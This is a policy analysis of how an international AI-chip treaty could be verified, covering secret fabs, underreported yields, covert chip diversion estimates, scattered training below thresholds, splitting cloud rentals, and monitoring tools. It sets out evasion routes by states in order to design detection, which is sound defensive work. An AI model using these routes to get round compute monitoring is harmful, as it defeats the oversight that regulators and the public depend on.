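Chip teardowns, the method TechInsights used to find the TSMC die, can reveal which company made a component and with what process. They require only one chip, but for the same reason they can't show how many were made. Company filings are a better source on quantity, and ChinaTalk expects more of them as Chinese designers list their shares. Customers' plans also help. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds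 up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If these are about as fast as the 950PR, the site would hold 80,000 H100-equivalents.

Satellite images can show a new fab being built, because it needs a large building, gas tanks, water treatment and a substation, but they can't show whether the machines inside are making 28-nanometre or 7-nanometre chips. Huali, for example, was already a well-known company, but the suppliers for its new line in Shanghai remained unidentified. CSIS expects Beijing to keep capacity and yields secret and thinks the United States may learn of major advances only one or two years later.

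### What a secret fab would need

Koopmanschap and Barten rule out covert fabs for now, but only fabs for frontier AI chips. A secret project could use enough chips of an older design, which SMIC makes without EUV. Scher and Thiergart say that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that regulations and whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect it.

A fab that finished 1,000 wafers a month, about 5% of SMIC's implied starting capacity, would produce 63 large dies per wafer, or 756,000 a year, including defective ones. At a yield of 40%, about 302,000 would work. If each were as fast as a 910B, which is about a third as fast as an H100, the fab would add roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. At a yield of 20%, it would add about 50,000. Even a pilot line finishing 100 wafers a month could add 5,000 to 10,000 a year. At a yield of 40%, two wafers would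 provide enough working dies to exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

| Need | Rough amount for 1,000 wafers a month | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | One or two immersion scanners, the most capable DUV machines | Delivery records, or a machine missing from its declared site |
| Other tools | Dozens of machines for etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement | Toolmakers' sales, orders for spare parts |
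| Staff | Several hundred people working in shifts | Engineers disappearing from known fabs, informants |
| Power | 3 to 10 MW | Electricity records, if the site has no other heavy use |
| Materials | 12,000 blank wafers a year, photoresist, special gases, ultrapure water | Suppliers' records, deliveries, waste treatment |
| Memory | About 1.2 million HBM stacks a year | Memory makers' records, a shrinking stockpile |
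| Time | Several years to build the plant and raise its yield | Satellite images, contractors |

A hidden fab would need surprisingly few immersion scanners. If each wafer needs 60 passes through a scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour, a thousand wafers take 300 of the roughly 720 hours in a month. One scanner is therefore enough for a thousand wafers a month, though the fab would want a spare. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of China's scanners might still miss the one or two in a hidden fab.

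Power use is also a weak signal. Across all its fabs, TSMC uses an average of roughly 2 megawatt-hours per wafer shipped. At that rate, 1,000 wafers a month would need about 3 MW. A small plant would be less efficient, because its clean rooms need filtered air day and night, so the table allows up to 10 MW. Many ordinary factories use that much. A smelter or power plant that could hide a data centre's power use could hide a small fab's more easily.

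The hardest requirements to meet are experience and memory chips. A fab needs engineers who can get hundreds of process steps to work together, and China's specialists in 7-nanometre production already work for a few companies. A finished building can still be far from mass production, as TSMC's second Arizona fab shows. If a fab were begun after a treaty took effect, inspectors would have years to notice the construction, the orders and the staff missing from existing companies.

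If the fab got its HBM from the old Samsung stockpile, it would use 1.2 million stacks a year and exhaust even an untouched stock of seven million in about six years. Otherwise the project would also need a secret memory plant, and currently even the Chinese companies that operate openly don't make HBM in volume. The project could use slower memory, but each processor would spend more time waiting for data.

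The finished chips may also be easier to find than the fab. At Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, a year's output at the higher yield would draw 100 MW, at least ten times as much as the fab. The state could spread the chips over many small sites, but this would mean slower links and more people who know about the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect small clusters to escape detection before small fabs do, because a fab remains larger than the smallest cluster that could be used to break the rules.

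Baker suggests looking for a secret fab by watching for construction and monitoring sales by companies that supply fabs with machines and materials. These methods should work fairly well against a new plant on an empty site. An existing fab that officially makes 28-nanometre chips would hide advanced production much better, because it already has clean rooms, gases, power, trained staff and possibly the right scanners. American export controls have let most such fabs in China buy advanced DUV tools, so a fab may legally acquire the equipment before anyone declares an advanced line.

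For this reason, a treaty should require states to declare every fab with immersion scanners, whatever its operator says it makes. Baker also proposes searching declared fabs for undeclared chipmaking machines and checking the buildings' designs for secret rooms, as in data centres. Inspectors could compare the number of scanners in each fab with the number ASML delivered, then check what each scanner is printing.

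### Diverting dies from a declared fab

A state could get the same 302,000 dies without building a secret fab by underreporting the yield of a declared one. A declared line that processes 5,000 wafers a month for AI chips produces 3.78 million dies a year, including defective ones. If the true yield is 40% and the fab reports 32%, it hides as many working dies as the secret fab would make in a year.

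An unexplained difference in yield of eight percentage points would attract attention at TSMC, but at SMIC, where yields are low and unstable, it could look like an ordinary bad year. Inspectors would have little history to compare it with, and yields on a new process such as N+3 may improve quickly from month to month. Testing the scrap would therefore matter more in China than in Taiwan.

Before inspectors arrive, diverting dies is clearly a better choice for a cheating state than building a secret fab. Diversion is cheap, takes months instead of years and needs fewer people to keep quiet. The state could store the dies until it needed them. Once inspectors count wafers, test the rejects and watch the scrap being destroyed, diverting 302,000 dies a year would be very hard, and a secret fab would become more attractive. But the state would have to have started building the fab years earlier,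 perhaps before it knew whether there would be a treaty.

A project could also combine the two by building a secret packaging plant, which is much easier than building a fab, and supplying it with dies stored before the treaty. Neither satellite images of fab construction nor wafer logs from after the treaty began would reveal this. The best evidence would be older wafer records from SMIC and TSMC, together with records of Huawei's memory purchases. Negotiators should ask for these records early, before anyone has a reason to hide or destroy them.

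### The covert-project estimate in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate how much computing China could hide. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement in which the United States and China let their stock of AI chips grow but sharply restrict research on better algorithms, and a supplement models covert projects.

A reader quotes its main estimate in the discussion under *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. If China began diverting chips competently a year before the agreement, and the United States carried out its side competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone later detects the project.

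The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. In one branch, the covert project has about 500,000. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarizes the estimate differently, saying that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be three million H100-equivalents, just above the top of the interval and twice the median.

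A simple formula helps to show which assumptions matter most, though it leaves out much that a full model would include:

hidden stock = W × c × r × f

Here *W* is the world's stock when the agreement starts, *c* is the share inside China, *r* is the part of China's stock acquired during the diversion period, and *f* is the fraction of those new chips that China diverts. About 9% of today's stock is inside China by ChinaTalk's figures, or about 10% with Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling. If the stock grows from 20 million at the end of 2025 to 200 million three years later, about 54% of it would be less than a year old. With a 9% share, China would have to divert about 15.5% of its new chips to reach the supplement's median.

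| Assumptions | Hidden H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World stock of 200 million, 9% in China, one year of diverting 15.5% | 1.5 million |
| Two years of diversion instead of one | 2.2 million |
| 18% of the world's stock in China | 3 million |
| China diverts only 2% of its new chips | 190,000 |
| World stock of 20 million, as today | 150,000 |

Extra preparation time makes a fairly small difference, because the stock grows so fast that older chips are a small share of it. The size of the world's stock strongly affects the absolute number, which is a reason to reach an agreement early. The fraction that China can divert matters just as much and is the hardest to estimate. By this formula, the supplement's interval corresponds to diverting 2% to 29% of new chips.

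The median diversion would be about 8% of all the AI chips in China. ChinaTalk's high estimate for domestic chips exceeds its central one by 196,000 H100-equivalents, or about 11% of the chips now in China. The current uncertainty about domestic production alone is therefore large enough to hide the median diversion. Better records from SMIC and Huawei would reduce this uncertainty, as would a longer period of declarations before the main limits took effect.

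The estimate also assumes a standard of "unambiguous evidence", and would be lower if strong suspicion were enough to trigger an inspection. Suspicious sales, a defector's account and an unexplained power supply might convince American intelligence officers without proving anything to the rest of the world.

The AI Futures Project says in a follow-up post that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. It also estimates that an AI project with a tenth of the computing power would advance six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times. In the scenario, confidence that no covert project exists by 2040 rests partly on lie detectors and on AI audits that protect private data, and nobody has shown that either would work well enough. These tools could help find a project after it had started, but a treaty signed soon would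 have to rely on counting, searches and informants.

### China's doubts about American production

Chinese officials would have the same problem on a larger scale. The factories that serve American designers produced more than 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A 1% error in their records could hide more than 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the secret Chinese fab in the example could make in a year.

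American designs would also get more computing out of each hidden wafer. With H100 dies and a 70% yield, a secret fab finishing 1,000 wafers a month would add about 530,000 H100-equivalents a year, roughly five times as much as the Chinese fab at its higher yield. The United States has experienced chipmakers, legal access to EUV machines and a large HBM producer, Micron. It also has fabs that make chips for its armed forces, where Chinese inspectors would be especially unwelcome.

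The AI 2040 estimate quoted above covers only Chinese diversion. If the five American technology giants kept their 71% share of the world's stock and diverted the same 15.5% of new chips for a year, they would hide about 12 million H100-equivalents. Listed companies would struggle to do this, because they have auditors, investors and employees who talk to journalists. But the US government could buy chips under classified contracts, and Beijing would have little reason to accept press coverage as proof of American compliance.

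China could not use equipment exports to check American fabs as Washington uses them to check Chinese ones, because Beijing has no authority over ASML or the main American and Japanese toolmakers. Under a treaty, these companies could give both governments the same list of machines and delivery sites, and Chinese toolmakers could do the same. Inspectors from each side could then visit the other's fabs, first investigating any scanner that its owner could not show them.

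## What uncounted chips could train

Estimates of how many AI chips might escape a treaty's count run from tens of thousands to more than a million. How much such an error matters depends on what those chips could train and how quickly. The time for a training run is

time = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that the chips keep up in practice. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, one H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft agreement, in about 12 days. A hundred thousand would get there in under three hours.

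### How many missing chips are too many

Recent frontier models took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest models trained over the internet had used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation behind the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Training a model on the scale of Grok 4 therefore takes roughly 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and some newer models have probably used more.

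| Uncounted H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 6 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 19 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 70 days |
| 1 million | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 7 days |

If a treaty only aimed to stop new training runs on the scale of Grok 4, 10,000 missing chips would be manageable, because inspectors would have almost two years to find them. Under the MIRI draft, the same chips could break the main rule in little more than a day, and even 1,000 missing chips are too many. A fab could hide 31,500 dies by understating its yield. H100s made from those dies could reach 10^24 FLOP in nine hours, or match Grok 4's training in about seven months.

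The danger from uncounted chips depends on who owns them as well as how many there are. Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million H100-equivalents might stay unaccounted for. Spread across thousands of careless companies, these would be much less dangerous than 50,000 held by one ministry.

The times in the table are near the fast end. Using 16-bit numbers would double them, and the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for a frontier data centre would make them two-thirds longer. A secret project would also need chips for experiments and would lose time to failed runs. These corrections might turn three hours into a day, which would not help inspectors much.

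### Why scattered chips achieve less

The formula assumes all the chips work as one cluster and exchange results after every update. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they do this several times a second. Data-centre cables can carry that traffic, but an ordinary internet connection can't. Epoch AI considered training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 of them, so training would last about 5,000 years.

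Researchers have found ways for sites to communicate much less during training. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before sharing the accumulated change. This cuts traffic 500-fold with a small loss of quality. Sites can cut it further by sending only the largest changes or by storing each number in fewer bits.

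The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from the experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a run on a single cluster. A hundred thousand H100s in groups of ten would then achieve about as much as 17,000 in one building, not counting time lost waiting for the network. Epoch calls this extrapolation naive, and nobody has tried training on anything like 10,000 sites. Even with a sixfold loss, a state with enough hidden chips could still finish the run, but it would take longer.

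### How the tolerable error shrinks

A count that is accurate enough today may not be in two years, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a study of past language models by Ho and colleagues (2024), which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 chips could do two years from now what 9,000 can do today.

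The recent rate may be much higher. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* reports that the trend in newer data "appears to be much faster", but gives no figure. The next table therefore uses the historical rate and two faster ones, chosen only as illustrations, to show how many H100s would match what 10,000 can do today.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
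|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (historical estimate) | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 10-fold (illustration) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 30-fold (illustration) | 330 | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

At the historical rate, it would take almost six years before 16 chips could do the work of today's 10,000. It would take less than three years at the tenfold rate and less than two at the thirtyfold rate. The rate strongly affects how long a chip register stays useful, and it is one of the least certain numbers in the scheme.

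Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about the steady trend, because inspectors might get little warning.

A treaty could slow this process. The MIRI draft prohibits much of the research that produces better algorithms, and it allows monitored training runs to use only approved techniques. But it can't undo algorithmic progress made before it takes effect, and MIRI imagines that delay lasting one to two years. By then, a run at the 10^24 ceiling could match one that takes between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP now. With tenfold yearly gains, it could match a run of 10^25 to 10^26, which is GPT-4's range or above. MIRI admits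 it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to build superintelligence with the methods available when the treaty begins. If it is enough, even an exact chip count will not prevent superintelligence from being built within the ceiling.

### Training across many small sites

"Distributed training" can mean two different things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reserves the term for runs across several large data centres and uses "decentralised training" for runs that pool the hardware of many contributors. Runs across large data centres pose little difficulty for a chip register. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could split a 10-gigawatt run among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but inspectors would already know about every site.

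Small sites are the harder case. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public demonstration so far. Participants trained a model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, and anyone with the right hardware could join or leave. Each participant trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent a summary of the changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. The model learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the training used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the MIRI draft's ceiling.

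The result was respectable but not outstanding. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Llama-2-70B, an older Meta model of similar size. It did worse on five of the other six tests, though Meta had trained its model on almost twice as many tokens. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and methods make the comparison imperfect.

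Each participant in the run needed at least eight B200s, or about 18 H100-equivalents in total, so under the MIRI draft every participant would have had to declare its hardware. The run therefore did not show that someone could train such a model without declaring any chips.

Epoch AI calculates that the computation used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, they would meet after about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen, because volunteers and start-ups would struggle to gather enough chips, and it does not expect them to catch up this decade. But a government could supply its own chips, and it could reach the MIRI draft's limit without matching the frontier, by using twice the computation that went into Covenant-72B.

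The draft's limit of 25 gigabits a second on links between undeclared machines is faster than almost any connection outside a data centre, but new training methods need far less. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives figures for a model with five billion weights trained across two sites, where each step takes one second to compute. To keep the chips busy 90% of the time, ordinary training needs 183 gigabits a second, while the new method needs 3, or 0.75 with stronger compression. Scattered training would still be illegal under the draft, however slow the links, but it would be hard to detect.

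MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this gap in the 16-chip threshold. Robi Rahman, a researcher there, built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger networks. He found that someone could, in principle, train a prohibited model on many groups of chips, each below the threshold. An inspector who found one group would see nothing illegal, and its owner could deny any connection with the others.

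MIRI's main remedy is a second limit, on memory. A set of chips would also count as a covered cluster if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total for 16 H100s. Newer chips have more memory, so this limit would reduce the number of them that an owner may keep undeclared, from six to four in the case of B300s. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites.

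Such a network would have tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to set up and maintain each one, and MIRI thinks it "highly unlikely" that all the sites would stay secret. MIRI also relies on whistleblowers, inspections of suspicious sites, and the initial search for existing chips, which should leave few for a cheater to collect.

The full paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), evaluates evasion of existing and proposed rules more generally and adds forensic accounting to the remedies. According to MIRI's summary, less than $4 billion of hardware in small groups would be enough to exceed 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in any current regulation. A large state could afford that, but it would have to acquire the chips (no more than 130,000 H100s, at about $31,000 each) without leaving a gap in the factory counts or sales records. So chip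 tracking is a better defence against scattered training than searching for the sites, provided that it starts before someone has built up a stock of chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI runs on ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This seems exaggerated for large training runs, which still need tens of thousands of specialised chips wherever those chips are, but the argument is much stronger for small runs. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces Koopmanschap and Barten's work, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce it. If so, better algorithms will keep making runs below that size more dangerous.

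### Gaming cards and rented chips

The MIRI draft's broad definition of an AI chip could cover gaming cards. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's rated capacity, so a gaming café with 48 of them would have a covered cluster. The café would make a poor training site, because each card has only 24 gigabytes of memory and the machines usually have slow connections.

Home computers have an even tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, machines with 60-megabit connections could train a model with at most about 600 million weights if they had to exchange a full set of uncompressed changes within ten minutes. Splitting one model across many machines avoids this limit because no machine has to hold or send the whole model. Pluralis Research, a start-up developing this approach, has used a volunteer network to train a model with 7.5 billion weights.

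The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second. Epoch calculates that 100 days at that rate would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times the MIRI draft's ceiling. AI training would probably get much less computation out of the same computers, because they would have to keep exchanging results. A project that recruits the public is also impossible to hide, so a government that wanted to comply could shut it down.

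Gaming cards are therefore a minor problem for now, but Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving steadily. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those machines, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to restrict research.

Renting is a more immediate concern, because the renter doesn't need to own any hardware. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 run would cost around a million dollars, which many companies could afford. The rented chips would stay on the register and in their declared racks. A customer could also divide the work among several cloud companies to stay below each one's reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks. If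 ten companies each hosted a tenth of a 10^24 run, each would see one customer using 100 H100s for 12 days, an unremarkable order.

Cloud companies, like banks, would have to verify their customers' identities. They would also have to give the inspectorate enough information to add up each customer's use across all providers. Under the MIRI draft, the inspectorate would monitor the rented chips anyway. States outside the treaty could still rent them, although Scher and colleagues mention banning such rentals as an option.

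### Getting more from existing models

A party with hidden chips might not need to train a new model. The draft lets people keep using models from before the treaty, many of which are free to download.

Reinforcement learning is one way to improve such a model. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that produced the best ones. The draft caps this kind of post-training at 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 28 hours.

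Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across sites than pre-training, because most of the machines only generate answers and can use a copy of the model that is a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect, another start-up in this field, used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, which began from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated answers did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. From the outside, most of such a project would look like ordinary inference. A treaty would have to state whether generating answers counts towards the limit, since counting only the updates would leave out most of the computing.

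Heavy inference, in which a model computes for longer to solve more difficult problems, is even harder to limit because no training cap applies to it. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence in this way. That judgement is now more than a year old, and MIRI has since cited anecdotal evidence that AI is starting to speed up development inside AI companies, as well as OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

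If models can do useful AI research, a hidden cluster could run them to search for better algorithms instead of training anything. Each success would reduce the number of chips needed for the eventual training run. Limits on the size of training runs would miss this research until late. MIRI's drafters say that controlling it would require more invasive monitoring of inference than their current framework includes.

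### From knowing where a chip is to knowing what it does

A declared hall of 100,000 H100s that normally serves a chatbot could complete a prohibited training run of 10^24 FLOP in one night. The seals would remain intact and replies to landmark servers would still arrive on time, so neither check would reveal the run.

Operators could try to rule this out with compute accounting, which means logging what every chip does and showing that too little chip time remains for a violation. The run takes only 2.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so the operator would have to account for more than 99.97% of the hall's chip time. Repairs and idle periods would leave a larger gap than that. For a site with 1,000 chips, accounting for 97% would be enough. Large halls are the easiest to find, but they need much more precise monitoring than small sites.

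A simpler approach is to make training impractical on chips meant for inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a hall into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that customers send and receive, but not the traffic of ordinary training. Low-communication training methods weaken this idea too, and MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests it against one of them. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo figures, the new method with strong compression needs about 1/240 of the bandwidth of ordinary training, so the bandwidth limit would have to be far tighter than designers once assumed.

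More direct methods examine the work itself. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers:

- security features in the chips, which record traces of what they do
- network taps, which copy the data that passes between chips
- sensors outside the chips, which measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
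- national intelligence work

Some researchers think whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could be used with relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how well these would work against a state with loyal staff. Taps, sensors and chips locked to run only under the agreed rules could give much stronger evidence, but a determined state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing hardware, and designers could build the locks into future chips. Taps and sensors monitor only the hardware they are attached to, so states would depend more on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to find undeclared sites.

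The six layers are also meant to catch larger violations than the smallest ones the MIRI draft prohibits. Baker, Kulp and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform nearly 40 times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The researchers are guardedly optimistic about catching a project of that size, but their optimism doesn't necessarily apply to one that reaches the limit with 1,000 chips in 12 days.

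In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) similarly judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to check sensitive records without revealing them. Their estimate already assumes that training across many sites works well, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work. Some other estimates are less cautious. For example, Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

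*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines how the parts might fit together. Network taps would record all traffic, but the inspectors would receive only a hash of each piece of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would later pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to put the matching data into a sealed system, which would check it and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose. The design uses existing components and is meant to be installed within weeks or months. The paper is a working draft. The system would still need guards and cameras to prevent tampering, and the paper doesn't settle how to tell cheating from a technical fault when a hash doesn't match.

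Researchers have made progress on several parts of such a system. In papers for a July 2026 workshop, MIRI researchers reported a classifier that detects training from a chip's memory use and power consumption. Scher and Thiergart had doubted in 2024 that such measurements would be reliable against a state trying to disguise its work. The new paper also proposes a way to build classifiers for disguised training. Another paper shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output exactly if they know how the owner arranged the hardware and software. Previously, inspectors might have had to accept an approximate match, which would have left room to hide other activity.

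The MIRI draft does not require these tools to be ready. Article VII calls for continuous on-site verification by inspectors, cameras and whatever technical methods are available. If the inspectorate decides that these methods can't give enough assurance for some chips, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Checking that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what a running chip is computing, but the owner loses all use of it.

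## What states and companies would have to accept

Under the MIRI draft agreement, a technical body could order owners to switch off their chips, and that body would answer to the United States and China. These two governments would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term. They could admit other members later or invite other states to take part in debates. The Council would decide by consensus, and each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

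Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no agreement would work without both countries, and a small council can change the rules quickly. The structure also gives either government broad power to block action.

| Decision | Who makes it | Effect if one government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Executive Council | No inspection, if the consensus rule applies |
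| Delivering equipment for making AI chips | Executive Council | No delivery |
| Urgently lowering a training limit | Head of the technical body | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Approving a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site | No training run |

The most serious problem is that a government suspected of hiding chips might be able to block the inspection. The draft models these "challenge inspections" on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite default: an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If a treaty with only two members used the same rule, nobody could vote, so every inspection either one requested would go ahead.

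The draft guards against deadlock by not making either government rely on the technical body. Each would also run its own checks with satellites, informants and other intelligence, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their missile treaties. A refused inspection would then itself be evidence. This suits two powers that already spy on each other, but a smaller state with no vote and few satellites would have to trust what the two powers told it.

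### An agency like the IAEA, or a register of factories

The IAEA spreads authority more widely. Its board has 35 member states and can find a country in breach of its obligations by a vote that the country cannot veto. The great powers can use their vetoes only if the board refers the case to the UN Security Council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that a similar agency check each country's AI regulation, and that countries without its certification be denied advanced chips. This would suit a treaty that let frontier training continue under rules, but it seems weaker for one that halted training, because the national regulator might be helping to hide the violation.

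Governments would have to accept much less under a global register of chip factories. A first version could list the fabs, memory plants and packaging plants with their main machines, and later versions could add the output and sales reports that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Governments could set this up without agreeing on which AI is dangerous. The register could not stop production or track chips after they left the factory, but it would give later inspectors several years of production records to compare with a state's declaration.

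### Taiwan's place in the system

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims Taiwan and would not sign a treaty that treated the island as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan would not become a party to the agreement, but it would declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open its chip plants to routine and challenge inspections.

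This solves the signature problem, but Taiwan would have to accept more than it does under the nuclear arrangement. China doesn't control the IAEA, but it would have a veto on the council overseeing the chip inspectorate, where Taiwan would have no seat. The inspectorate would also be inspecting the industry on which much of Taiwan's economy depends.

Under Article VI of the draft, the technical body would by default refuse sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Read literally, this would stop ASML from supplying TSMC. A special arrangement could treat Taiwan as a party, but equipment sales between parties need the Executive Council's consensus. Beijing could therefore block new machines for TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or Arizona, just as Washington could block them for SMIC. Because TSMC has so many plants under way, this veto would give Beijing strong leverage.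 Negotiators could reduce that leverage by approving spare parts and replacement machines for monitored fabs in advance.

Taiwan remains a source of tension between the United States and China. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Donald Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

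### Trade secrets in fabs and customer lists

A cheater is most likely to falsify a fab's yield, which is also among the figures most valuable to a competitor because it shows what a chip costs to make. Washington could also use SMIC's yield to judge how well its export controls were working. Customer lists are sensitive too, since wafer orders show months in advance which designers are expanding.

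The draft's detailed protections for confidential information cover training runs. Developers must show the technical body their code and data, but the body must supervise and log its staff's access, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The same principle could work in chip factories. Inspectors would read wafer logs on a computer that stays in the plant and report only whether the totals balance. Codes could replace customers' names unless inspectors found a discrepancy and needed to know whose dies were missing.

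It is harder to stop inspectors from learning from what they see. An experienced engineer can learn a lot by walking through a fab, and SMIC would value what a Chinese inspector saw at TSMC. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this through "managed access", which lets a plant cover equipment and switch off screens as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way. A fab could hide its machine settings and still let inspectors count wafers and test scrap. Scher and colleagues accept that verification would risk leaking some sensitive information.

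### Military and intelligence data centres

Article V covers military and intelligence data centres as well as commercial ones. For sensitive sites, Article VII allows more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they enter.

Automated monitoring is one of the least developed parts of the system. Until it improves, the checks would be weakest at the sites where a government could most easily hide a project. The draft treaty also requires states to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify, which an army that relied on AI for intelligence or cyber defence would be reluctant to do.

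Exempting a small number of military chips would not help much. A cluster of only about 32 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the capacity of one Blackwell rack, could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year.

Governments would also have to reveal where their chips are. START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, offers a precedent, since the two sides exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. But Scher and colleagues want chips in declared facilities partly because they would be easier to disable if a state broke the treaty, so a military planner could reasonably see the register as a list of targets. Article VII also mentions mechanisms that would let the council switch off chips remotely. The consensus rule would prevent either government from using these mechanisms alone, but an attacker who broke into the system could use them without the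 council's approval.

### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they think someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft is therefore meant to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment away from states that do not join.

The proposal also requires authorisation and tracking for sales of other chips made at 28 nanometres or below to states outside the treaty. This would cover the processors in most phones and computers, so a state that stayed out would need permission for much of its ordinary electronics trade. Members could buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and use them under supervision.

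To enforce these denials, the coalition would need the Netherlands, which is home to ASML, South Korea, which has the largest memory makers, and Japan, which has other important toolmakers. The chips that outsiders already own would keep working for years.

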